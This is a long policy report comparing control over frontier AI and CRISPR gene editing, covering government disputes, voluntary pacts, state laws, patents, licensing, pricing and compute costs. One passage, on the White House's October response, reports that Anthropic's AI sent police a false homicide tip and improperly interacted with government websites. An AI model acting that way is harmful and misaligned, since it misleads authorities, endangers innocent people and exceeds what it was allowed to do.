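Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes a narrower version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a company taking the contract while keeping control over lawful uses of an essential system, because its military customers cannot be sure what they will be able to do with it.

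Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations. It was setting terms for its own product, as many suppliers do, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another product. A customer who dislikes a seller's terms can refuse to buy, but the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from private companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. According to evidence that Lin said nobody had rebutted, those measures could have cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Few companies would criticise the government if they expected a penalty of that size.

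The government's argument justifies choosing a different supplier but not the wider boycott. The argument would be stronger if there were no other supplier. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if all of them refused the same lawful use, they could impose a limit on the military that no legislature had approved. That did not happen in February. OpenAI agreed to a deal the same day, which also shows how little one company can prevent by refusing.

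The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed Anthropic in court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it argues that neither the company nor the Pentagon can replace legislation. Amodei's successor could drop the two bans, and a future secretary of war could reverse any promise the Pentagon makes today. A law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind every agency and supplier and leave Anthropic much less to negotiate.

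### A pact without an enforcer

Trump has mostly preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies to new laws. On 29 September 2026, four days after the Pentagon's victory in Washington, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI.

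Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to monitor their models internally, bring in outside evaluators and have independent board members oversee the work. Duball calls the approach self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

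Trump called the pact "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks it risks bad publicity and the president's anger. Independent board oversight is also a weak safeguard at Meta and xAI, because their controlling shareholders can replace the directors.

Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, judged it a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

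Such a start has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, including one to test their models for dangerous uses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said the companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, the federal government was still relying on voluntary commitments. The new pact also mentions future "laws or regulations", but only vaguely.

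The government has also sought to see models before the public does. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for early access. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). This could help agencies prepare for a dangerous capability, but it does not itself give them the power to stop a release.

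In October the White House took a harder line after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had improperly interacted with government websites. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

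A task force's order to report incidents is hard to enforce without a law that defines an incident and sets a penalty. The companies may obey it anyway, because the federal government buys their products, controls exports of the chips they use, and had recently shown what it was prepared to do to Anthropic. This leverage makes informal demands effective, but it also lets officials apply them unevenly and leaves companies with no clear rule to follow or challenge.

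### What state laws require

The clearest binding duties on frontier developers in the US come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, which gives officials some information about systems the public cannot test.

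New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the general deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

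The audits address a weakness in the other two laws, which rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. The audits resemble the outside evaluations in the Joint Commitment, except that they are required by law.

The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A public finding that a company had hidden an incident could cost it much more in lost customers and lawsuits. But the laws mainly require disclosure, and California officials who read an alarming report about a model cannot use SB 53 to forbid its release.

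State laws are also vulnerable to the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot repeal a state law, but courts can strike one down and Congress can override it.

### Should competitors be allowed to cooperate on safety?

Leading AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which protects competition, so that they can work together on safety. The case for an exemption starts from a problem that no company can solve alone. Suppose two developers each believe their next model is too dangerous to release this year, but each expects the other to release anyway. Each would prefer to wait, but only if the other does too.

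AI companies could agree to delay their products together, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product looks very much like one. Private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer might advise companies against even discussing a delay.

If AI developers agreed to pause for the sake of safety, that motive might not protect them under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

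Critics reply that the companies seeking the exemption already dominate the industry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Established developers could agree on safety tests that only they can afford, or present a pause as a precaution when it protects their profits. Cooperation can even make products less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled the case.

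Much useful cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. Companies can usually warn one another about a security flaw or share a method of testing for dangerous capabilities, since neither limits prices or output. If companies notify the government of joint research, a 1984 law already reduces the damages they could face.

An agreement to delay or limit a model is the difficult case. Congress could allow one on the condition that a public agency first approves its terms, publishes them and sets an end date. This would address the main fear of developers who want to coordinate, and the agency would decide whether a pause serves the public, a decision that a general exemption would leave to the companies.

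### How China directs its AI companies

In China, the government has more ways to direct companies and faces fewer obstacles in court. Its main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that could undermine state power. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

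In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that turned these principles into tests. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions to check its model's answers. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, but no more than 5% of a set that it should. The second limit makes it harder for a developer to comply by having the model refuse everything that sounds political. In the US, by contrast, a company mostly decides for itself which political questions its model will answer.

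The state can also act from inside a company. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would have little legal basis to refuse the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused.

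The nearest Chinese parallel to the Pentagon dispute involves Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba. In October 2020 he publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company he controlled. The listing would have been the largest in history. Officials cited changes in regulation, but many observers saw the halt as punishment for his criticism. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months and later gave up control of Ant. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sued the US government, won in one court and continued to criticise the government.

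Chinese companies have some room to bargain with their government, because it wants them to catch up with American companies as well as to control what their models generate. The first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard that no language model could reliably meet. The final version replaced this with a call for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted models that they do not offer to the public in China. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that these rules send a strong signal in favour of growth and give the Chinese public little protection.

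The government's control also weakens once a company publishes a model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Chinese rules could still govern the chatbot that DeepSeek ran in China, but not copies of the model run by others abroad.

### Companies that do the work of governments

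VandeHei and Allen argue that American AI companies are building a national system of self-government. With few federal rules, the companies write many of their own safety standards and judge whether they have met them. In December 2026, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also agreed to ten principles for responsible development, known as the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse explains in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

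The companies are also planning how to share wealth, which governments usually do through taxes and public spending. VandeHei and Allen describe three plans, each of which would put different people in charge of the money:

- Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. If the company were worth $2 trillion, that stake would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. With earlier pledges from founders and employees, about 20% of its shares are meant for the public good.
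- Elon Musk has promised every American child one share of SpaceX, which would cost about $10.5 billion, or roughly $145 a child. He has not explained how he would distribute the shares.
- Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which could pay returns directly to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. Congress would probably have to approve it.

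These sums could do a great deal of good, and a company can pledge shares faster than Congress can pass a tax. But donors, unlike taxpayers, can choose which public purposes to fund. If Anthropic's fund spends $100 billion on causes that most Americans think unimportant, voters cannot remove its managers. Musk's gift would avoid this problem by letting the recipients decide, although one share each would give them almost no influence over SpaceX.

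Altman's plan, which is still preliminary, comes closest to ordinary public finance, but it could also change who controls OpenAI. The state-backed investor in ByteDance's subsidiary owns only 1% of it but has a seat on the board. Depending on the rights attached to the shares, a 5% stake in OpenAI might give Washington only dividends, or also a director who takes part in decisions about new models.

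## Who controls gene-editing tools?

Ordinary laboratories can buy what they need to edit genes, so control over gene editing comes mainly from the power to withhold permission or payment. Patent holders can sue, regulators can refuse to approve a treatment, and insurers or health services can refuse to pay for it. Lawyers have argued over the patents for more than ten years.

### Who invented CRISPR editing?

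Two groups claim rights to the standard CRISPR-Cas9 method. The first is the University of California, the University of Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jennifer Doudna of Berkeley. The second is MIT, Harvard and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts where Feng Zhang works.

The California group applied for a patent in May 2012, based on experiments in test tubes. Broad applied that December, based on experiments in living cells. According to the Broad Institute's *For journalists* (2025), Broad asked for accelerated examination, paid a $70 fee, and received its patent first, in April 2014.

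The most valuable gene-editing rights cover use in eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and include the cells of people, animals and plants, but not bacteria. The holder of these rights can charge for most commercial uses in medicine and farming.

The US now gives a patent to the first inventor to file, but these applications fall under an older rule that favoured the first to invent. As the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026) explains, an inventor could win under that rule either by being the first to make the invention work, which lawyers call reduction to practice, or by conceiving it first and then developing it diligently until it worked. Conception means a definite and permanent idea of the whole invention, complete enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research.

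Suppose Anna draws a new kind of lock in January and has a working one in October, while Ben has the idea in March and a working lock in August. Anna gets the patent if her drawing was complete and she kept working on the lock. If she had only a rough plan and still had to discover how to make the lock turn, Ben gets it.

In the CRISPR patent dispute, the California group's evidence of when it conceived the invention included a notebook page dated 1 March 2012 by Martin Jinek, a scientist in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. The Broad Institute had the method working in human cells by 5 October 2012. In February 2022 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US patent office, ruled for Broad. It cited emails in which the California group's scientists called their results "disappointing" and reported "no good news", and concluded that they had not yet fully conceived the invention.

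The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, set that decision aside on 12 May 2025. It held that inventors can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. The inventors' doubts mattered only if they led to design changes, and the board should also have considered whether other scientists could have built the system with routine methods. The court did not decide who invented the system first. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* reported that the court upheld a separate finding that the California group's early applications did not adequately describe a working system in eukaryotic cells.

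The legal scholar Sherkow (2025), in *A "Bare Hope of a Result"*, called the ruling self-contradictory. He argued that conception happens in an inventor's mind, so another laboratory's success reveals little about what Jinek was thinking. He also thought the ruling conflicted with the same court's 2018 decision that the California group had no reasonable expectation of success in eukaryotic cells. His first objection is only partly convincing, because other laboratories' results can help to show whether Jinek's idea was complete enough for others to use, even if they cannot show how confident Jinek was.

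The board considered those results and ruled for Broad again on 26 March 2026. Some laboratories had succeeded soon after the California group published its work, but the board found that they had more than ordinary skill. Others had failed, including some of the group's own collaborators. IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* quotes the board as finding that the group's inventors were still identifying important aspects of the invention after Broad had made it work. Morrison Foerster's *The PTAB Reaffirms Priority Decision for CRISPR IP* (2026) notes that the decision gives Broad's 13 patents and one application priority over the California group's 14 applications.

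The California group filed a notice of appeal in May 2026 (Tesfaye, 2026, *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the appeal to be difficult because the board carefully applied the court's test and the court usually defers to the board on questions of fact. The previous appeal took more than three years. If this one takes as long, it will end in 2029, four years before the earliest of the disputed patents expires.

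Even a final victory for Broad would not give it sole control. The California group has other US patents that are not specific to eukaryotic cells, and Broad says a company might need a licence from both sides. Two more claimants, the South Korean company ToolGen and the chemical supplier Sigma-Aldrich, have cases that are on hold until this one ends. Wilson Sonsini says successful applicants may get several extra years of protection to make up for the time these proceedings took.

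### A different answer in Europe

In October 2025 the European Patent Office revoked one of Broad's main patents on CRISPR in eukaryotic cells because it considered the invention obvious. Several groups had edited such cells soon after the California group's June 2012 article, and the office took this as evidence that a skilled scientist would have expected success. The American board looked at many of the same events but attributed the successes to unusually capable laboratories. The two offices applied different legal tests, and Broad now has a strong position in the US and a weak one in Europe.

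The California group also has a problem in Europe, because its first application did not mention the PAM, the short DNA sequence that Cas9 needs beside its target. If that omission makes the application inadequate, the group cannot rely on its filing date, and its own article counts against it as an earlier publication. An appeal board indicated in 2024 that it considered the application inadequate, and the group gave up two of its most important European patents before the board ruled. The group obtained another European patent in February 2025, which opponents have challenged.

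The law firm Mewburn Ellis reported in the first half of 2026 that no foundational patent covering eukaryotic or therapeutic uses had yet survived opposition and appeal in Europe. It expected no decision in the main appeals before 2028. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, says some of the earliest and broadest patents may expire before the disputes end.

An uncertain patent can still give its holder leverage. ToolGen claims rights to a technique for combining Cas9 with its guide before delivering them to cells. It has sued the makers of Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, in Britain, the Netherlands and the US, and at the EU's Unified Patent Court. ToolGen says it wants compensation and does not want to limit patients' access, but it has asked courts for injunctions that could limit that access.

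In late May 2026 the European Patent Office revoked the patent at the centre of ToolGen's first European lawsuits. *While losing at the EPO, ToolGen escalates battle against Vertex in Europe* (Klos, 2026) reports that ToolGen's newer suits rely on other patents and can continue, and that the High Court in London planned to hear the British claims in November. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a treatment may choose to pay for a licence rather than risk losing several such cases.

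### How surrogate licensing works

The universities and institutes that own CRISPR patents have handed many decisions about their use to companies. In *CRISPR, Surrogate Licensing, and Scientific Discovery* (2017), the legal scholars Contreras and Sherkow called these companies "surrogates", because they take over a university's job of licensing its inventions. The arrangement usually works as follows:

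1. A research institution patents a discovery made by its scientists, often with public money.
2. The institution and one of the inventors form a company.
3. The institution gives the company exclusive rights over a broad field, such as all human therapies, in return for shares, fees or royalties.
4. The company chooses a few products to develop itself.
5. Anyone else who wants to work in that field must ask the company for a sublicence.

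| Patent holder | Company | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Broad Institute and its partners | Editas Medicine, which Zhang co-founded | Human therapies |
| University of California and University of Vienna | Caribou Biosciences, which Doudna co-founded | Several fields; it passed rights over human therapies to Intellia Therapeutics and rights over major crops to DuPont Pioneer, now part of Corteva |
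| Emmanuelle Charpentier | CRISPR Therapeutics, which she co-founded | Human therapies |
| Emmanuelle Charpentier | ERS Genomics, which she also co-founded | Most other commercial uses |

An exclusive licence for human therapies can cover every edit to any of the roughly 20,000 human genes, for every disease. Contreras and Sherkow feared that this would create a bottleneck.

*Dividing the Spoils of CRISPR* (2017) illustrates the danger of giving one company control of a whole field with an imaginary group of 100 companies, all able to develop a CRISPR treatment. If a university gives each of them a non-exclusive licence for one disease or gene, they pursue 100 treatments over five years. If it gives 50 companies exclusive licences for one target each, they pursue 50. If it gives the whole field to a single surrogate, a company that can license the technology to others, the surrogate works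 on five targets, puts 20 aside for later and passes 25 to other companies. The surrogate arrangement earns the university the most money but produces the least development.

Those numbers are assumptions, and the example leaves out the main argument for exclusive rights, which is that investors may not pay for expensive trials if a rival can copy the result. Contreras and Sherkow accept this argument for an ordinary drug but think it is weaker for a tool that works on thousands of genes, because a company could have exclusive rights to its own target while others used the tool on other genes.

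Events since 2017 support both sides. CRISPR Therapeutics, a surrogate, developed Casgevy with the larger drug company Vertex, and it might have struggled to raise money without exclusive rights. Editas had its own treatment for sickle cell disease but abandoned it in 2024 after failing to find a partner. It still earns money from Casgevy because Vertex took a licence from it in December 2023, as US regulators were approving the treatment. Editas received $50 million upfront, plus annual fees, and shares some of the income with Broad and Harvard. In 2026 it was still preparing for the first human trial of a new treatment for inherited high cholesterol (Editas Medicine, 2026).

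Broad says its "inclusive innovation" model reduces the risk of a bottleneck. Editas chooses its target genes first, and after an initial period other companies can apply to work on genes that Editas is not pursuing. This is better than an unconditional monopoly, but a company must reveal its interest in a gene to find out whether the gene is available.

The public paid for much of the original research. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows American universities to own inventions they make with federal money. Sherkow and Contreras (2018), in *Intellectual Property, Surrogate Licensing, and Precision Medicine*, describe the common complaint that taxpayers pay once for the research and again through high prices. The Act lets a federal agency force a patent holder to license an invention in some circumstances, but no agency used that power in the law's first forty years. The campaign group Knowledge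 Ecology International (2017) asked the US health department for a specific policy on licensing federally funded CRISPR inventions.

Academic scientists can generally use CRISPR for research without paying the patent holders. Broad makes its tools and patents freely available to universities and non-profit organisations. Since 2013 Zhang's laboratory has shared materials with more than 3,000 institutions in 75 countries through Addgene, a non-profit repository. Companies need a licence even for internal research, although Broad offers non-exclusive licences for this to any company.

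American academics can use gene-editing tools freely only because the patent holders let them, since a US court ruled in 2002 that a university's ordinary research is not exempt from patent law. This permission usually doesn't cover selling products. If a university scientist discovers a treatment with the free tools, only a company with permission from Editas or one of its rivals may be able to develop it.

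### Patent licences as private law

A patent holder can also use a licence to forbid things that no law prohibits. In 2016 Broad licensed CRISPR-Cas9 to the seed company Monsanto for use in agriculture, on condition that Monsanto did not use it to make gene drives or sterile seeds, or to work on tobacco products. With sterile seeds, farmers could not replant part of their harvest and would have to buy new seed every year.

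Christi Guerrini and three co-authors discussed ethical conditions in patent licenses in a 2017 article, "The rise of the ethical license". A patent holder can introduce such conditions faster than a legislature can pass a law, because legislators may take years to understand a new technology. The holder can write a condition in an afternoon and apply it in every country where it has a patent. Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists who first proposed CRISPR gene drives, has suggested using his patent rights to make researchers disclose their plans before starting experiments.

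The Broad Institute's unelected officials decided that sterile seeds were unacceptable and herbicide-resistant crops were acceptable, and the farmers and consumers affected had no say. A different patent holder might ban something that most people want, or set no ethical conditions at all. Monsanto also gave up little by accepting the Broad's conditions, since it had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds.

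Enforcement depends almost entirely on the patent holder. If Monsanto had broken its promise, Broad could have ended the licence and sued for patent infringement, but a farmer who bought sterile seed would probably have had no right to enforce the contract. Broad would also have had to discover the breach, which might have occurred inside a private laboratory, and it might have hesitated to sue a company that paid it royalties.

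Anthropic's bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons were also contractual promises, and the company could not see whether the military kept them. A patent holder has more power in one respect, because it can sue people who never signed a contract. But it has this power only in countries where the patent is valid, and Broad's losses in Europe have already reduced its power there.

The control that an ethical licence gives a patent holder ends when the patent expires. From then on, anyone who has not signed a separate contract can use the invention for any lawful purpose, including those the patent holder used to forbid. US courts do not allow patent holders to collect royalties for use after that date, so they also lose their main way of rewarding compliance. An ethical licence can therefore protect the public for some years while a legislature decides what to do, but it cannot permanently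 replace a law. Newer patents on improved editors may prolong the patent holders' influence, but only over people who need the improvements.

### Seeds and European rules

In farming, Corteva, one of the largest seed companies, controls its competitors' access to much of the technology. It has an exclusive agricultural licence from the California group and grants sublicences to others, as Meshaka explains in *Crispr/Cas9* (2026), published on the site of a French organisation that campaigns on genetically modified crops. In 2017 Corteva's predecessor, DuPont Pioneer, agreed with Broad to offer both sides' agricultural patents together. This let plant breeders get the main rights in a single negotiation, but it also meant that a small seed company might have to ask a much larger rival for permission to use CRISPR.

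The seed industry was already concentrated. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture calculated that Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, and Corteva together made about 72% of US retail sales of maize seed and 66% of soybean seed sales between 2018 and 2020. Worldwide, the campaign groups ETC Group and GRAIN estimated in 2025 that Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF had slightly more than half of the commercial seed market. Corteva announced plans that year to separate its seed and pesticide businesses, but the split would not by itself reduce its share of seed sales.

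Most of the big mergers came before gene-edited crops reached the market in any quantity, so CRISPR did not cause this concentration. It could help smaller companies by lowering regulatory costs. A study commissioned by the pesticide and seed industry put the average cost of bringing a genetically modified trait to market at $115 million, more than a third of it for regulation. If governments treat simple gene edits like conventional breeding, much of that regulatory cost disappears, and patents become a larger part of the barrier to small breeders.

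In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the European Union's member states agreed on new rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", which include CRISPR. Plants with limited changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would escape most of the EU's law on genetically modified organisms. Their seed would need a special label, but food made from them would not. Plants with more extensive changes would remain under the stricter law. The agreement sets a two-year gap before the rules apply, so the older law still governs all these crops in late 2026.

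Patents were among the hardest subjects in the negotiations. Under the European system of plant variety rights, a breeder may use a competitor's protected variety to develop a new one and then sell it. Some European countries also let breeders experiment with a patented plant, but a breeder needs a licence to sell a variety that still contains the patented trait.

The European Parliament voted in 2024 to ban patents on all plants made with new gene-editing techniques, but the final agreement dropped the ban. A company that wants lighter regulation for a plant must disclose the relevant patents and patent applications, which will appear in a public database. It can also choose to declare that it is willing to license them on fair terms. The European Commission must study how patents affect breeders and farmers.

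Meshaka argues that removing traceability and labelling will strengthen large companies and make small seed producers less certain of their legal position. The concern is reasonable, because a breeder may be unable to tell whether a useful gene in a field came from a competitor's laboratory or from nature. The database should help, but it will not make a licence affordable or require a patent holder to grant one. An enforceable right to a licence at a reasonable price would have protected small breeders better than a voluntary declaration.

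### Prices and approvals in medicine

Casgevy treats sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, beta thalassaemia. It costs about $2.2 million in the US, before hospital charges. Vertex reported that 39 patients had received it by the end of September 2025, almost two years after Britain became the first country to approve it. The company has estimated that about 60,000 people in the markets it serves could be eligible.

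The price is only one reason for the slow start. Patients may need several rounds of cell collection, after which the manufacturer takes months to edit and test the cells. Patients then undergo chemotherapy to make room in their bone marrow for the edited cells. The chemotherapy can cause infertility and usually requires weeks in hospital. Only specialised centres can provide this treatment. Even if Casgevy were cheaper, most people with sickle cell disease, who live in sub-Saharan Africa, still could not get it.

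Patent fees probably explain little of the price. Vertex agreed to pay Editas between $10 million and $40 million a year until 2034. If Vertex treats 60 people in a year and pays the minimum, the fee is about $167,000 per patient, less than a tenth of the list price, and it falls as more people are treated. The lack of close substitutes better explains why Vertex can set a high price. A rival gene therapy, Lyfgenia, has a higher list price of $3.1 million. In 2023 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group, judged that either treatment would be good value at $1.35 million to $2.05 million, because sickle cell disease is so damaging and expensive to manage.

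Large buyers can bargain for better terms. England's health service negotiated a confidential discount, and more than 30 US states have joined a federal programme that ties payments for sickle cell gene therapies to their results. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay has no comparable bargaining power.

The case of KJ Muldoon suggested another way to develop such treatments. KJ was born in Philadelphia in 2024 with a rare mutation that kept his liver from removing ammonia from his blood. A team led by the doctors Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed a gene editor to correct that one mutation, and he received the first dose in February 2025, when he was about six months old. His condition improved enough for him to go home that June, though he still needs monitoring.

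No company could expect to profit from a drug for one baby. Universities and manufacturers contributed materials and work, and Musunuru compared the cost with that of a liver transplant, about $800,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the treatment within about a week of receiving the application. A treatment for a different mutation could reuse most of the editor's components with a new guide. But if regulators demanded a complete set of new tests for every guide, few hospitals could afford to make another such treatment.

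In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, and the agency published draft guidance on it in early 2026. Under this pathway, evidence from a small number of patients with different mutations could support approval of a family of customised treatments. That would move some control from drug companies to hospitals that can design gene editors. The hospitals would still depend on a few manufacturers of medical-grade materials and, if the hospitals began to charge for treatments, on patent holders.

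Regulators have the most direct power to stop a treatment. In October 2025 the FDA suspended two late-stage trials by Intellia after a patient suffered severe liver damage; the patient later died. The agency allowed one of the trials to resume in January 2026. Intellia owned the product, had the necessary licences and had already paused dosing voluntarily, but it could not restart without the FDA's consent. Congress can restrict the FDA in turn, and since 2015 it has barred the agency from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

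Regulatory approval lets a company sell a treatment but does not oblige anyone to buy it. Access to Casgevy for sickle cell disease in England therefore depended as much on NICE, the country's drug assessment body, as on the regulator. In early 2024 NICE provisionally declined to recommend the treatment, although the British regulator had already found it safe and effective. NICE changed its position in January 2025, after a new commercial agreement.

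### The United States and China

The US government has no gene-editing equivalent of its export controls on AI chips, because no single machine or material is both essential and made only by American allies. Many American biotechnology companies depend on Chinese suppliers. In a 2024 survey by BIO, the American industry's trade association, 79% of the companies that replied had at least one contract with a China-based or Chinese-owned manufacturer. The government has therefore relied mostly on its power as a customer and regulator.

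The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, restricts federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". It also restricts contracts with companies that use those suppliers for government work. An early draft named five companies, including the DNA-sequencing company BGI and the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final law instead uses a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and gives the White House budget office a year to publish another list. Many existing contracts can continue for up to five years.

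The law does not bar American companies from using Chinese suppliers for private business, but many will want to keep the option of working for the government. Replacing a manufacturer can take years because regulators must approve the new one. Small companies may find this particularly hard and could end up depending on a few large Western manufacturers.

In June 2025 the FDA halted new clinical trials that would send Americans' living cells to China and other "hostile countries" for genetic engineering. A Justice Department rule that took effect that spring also limits bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data. Supporters of these measures point out that Chinese companies must cooperate with state intelligence work and that a person cannot replace a stolen genome. The measures also slow trials and reduce cooperation between American and Chinese scientists.

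China is strong enough in many areas of gene editing to continue without American help. Its scientists were the first to put CRISPR-edited cells into a patient, in 2016. Chinese hospitals can try new editors in people quickly because they can begin small studies led by their own researchers without the full application that a company needs to test a drug for sale. A state-owned Chinese company bought Syngenta in 2017, and China approved a gene-edited soybean in 2023 and a gene-edited wheat in 2024. Chinese researchers have also patented alternatives to Cas9, which could free the country's seed companies from paying Broad or the California group.

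In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned that the US was in danger of falling behind and recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years. China restricts foreign access to its citizens' genetic material, and in December 2023 it banned Chinese companies from exporting gene-editing technology for use in humans.

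## Do AI and gene editing by their nature favour a few controllers?

Winner asked whether control of a technology by a few people or organisations is "an unavoidable social response to intractable properties in the things themselves", or whether a government, a ruling class or some other institution imposed that control for its own purposes. The technology requires a few controllers only in the first case, though it may still suit them in the second.

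Whether AI and gene editing favour a few controllers depends on the activity. Training a frontier model costs far more than running or copying one, and bringing a medicine to market costs far more than editing cells in a dish.

### Training, running and copying an AI model

The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI had forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

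These figures cover only the final run, which produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese developers, final runs took 23% of MiniMax's $141 million budget and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million budget.

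A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concluded that no academic group, open-source project or start-up could raise the money for future frontier training runs. He also pointed out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

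More efficient algorithms do little to open the AI frontier to newcomers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. Newcomers can therefore afford last year's capabilities much sooner than this year's, but the best-funded developers use the same savings to push the frontier further.

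Using a strong model costs very little. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million that it generates. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

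Running a private copy costs more. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and fills the memory of about eighteen H100 chips. Denain and Wu assume that a similar chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At that rate, eighteen would cost roughly $240,000 to $470,000 a year, which a university or a medium-sized company could afford.

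Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. If the model is closed, someone would first have to steal the weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs.

However, the number of copies someone can run depends on how many chips they have. An owner of a million H100s could run more than 50,000 copies of Kimi K3 at eighteen chips each, while the university runs one. If power comes from setting millions of AI agents to work, it will depend on who owns the compute, even when everyone has the weights.

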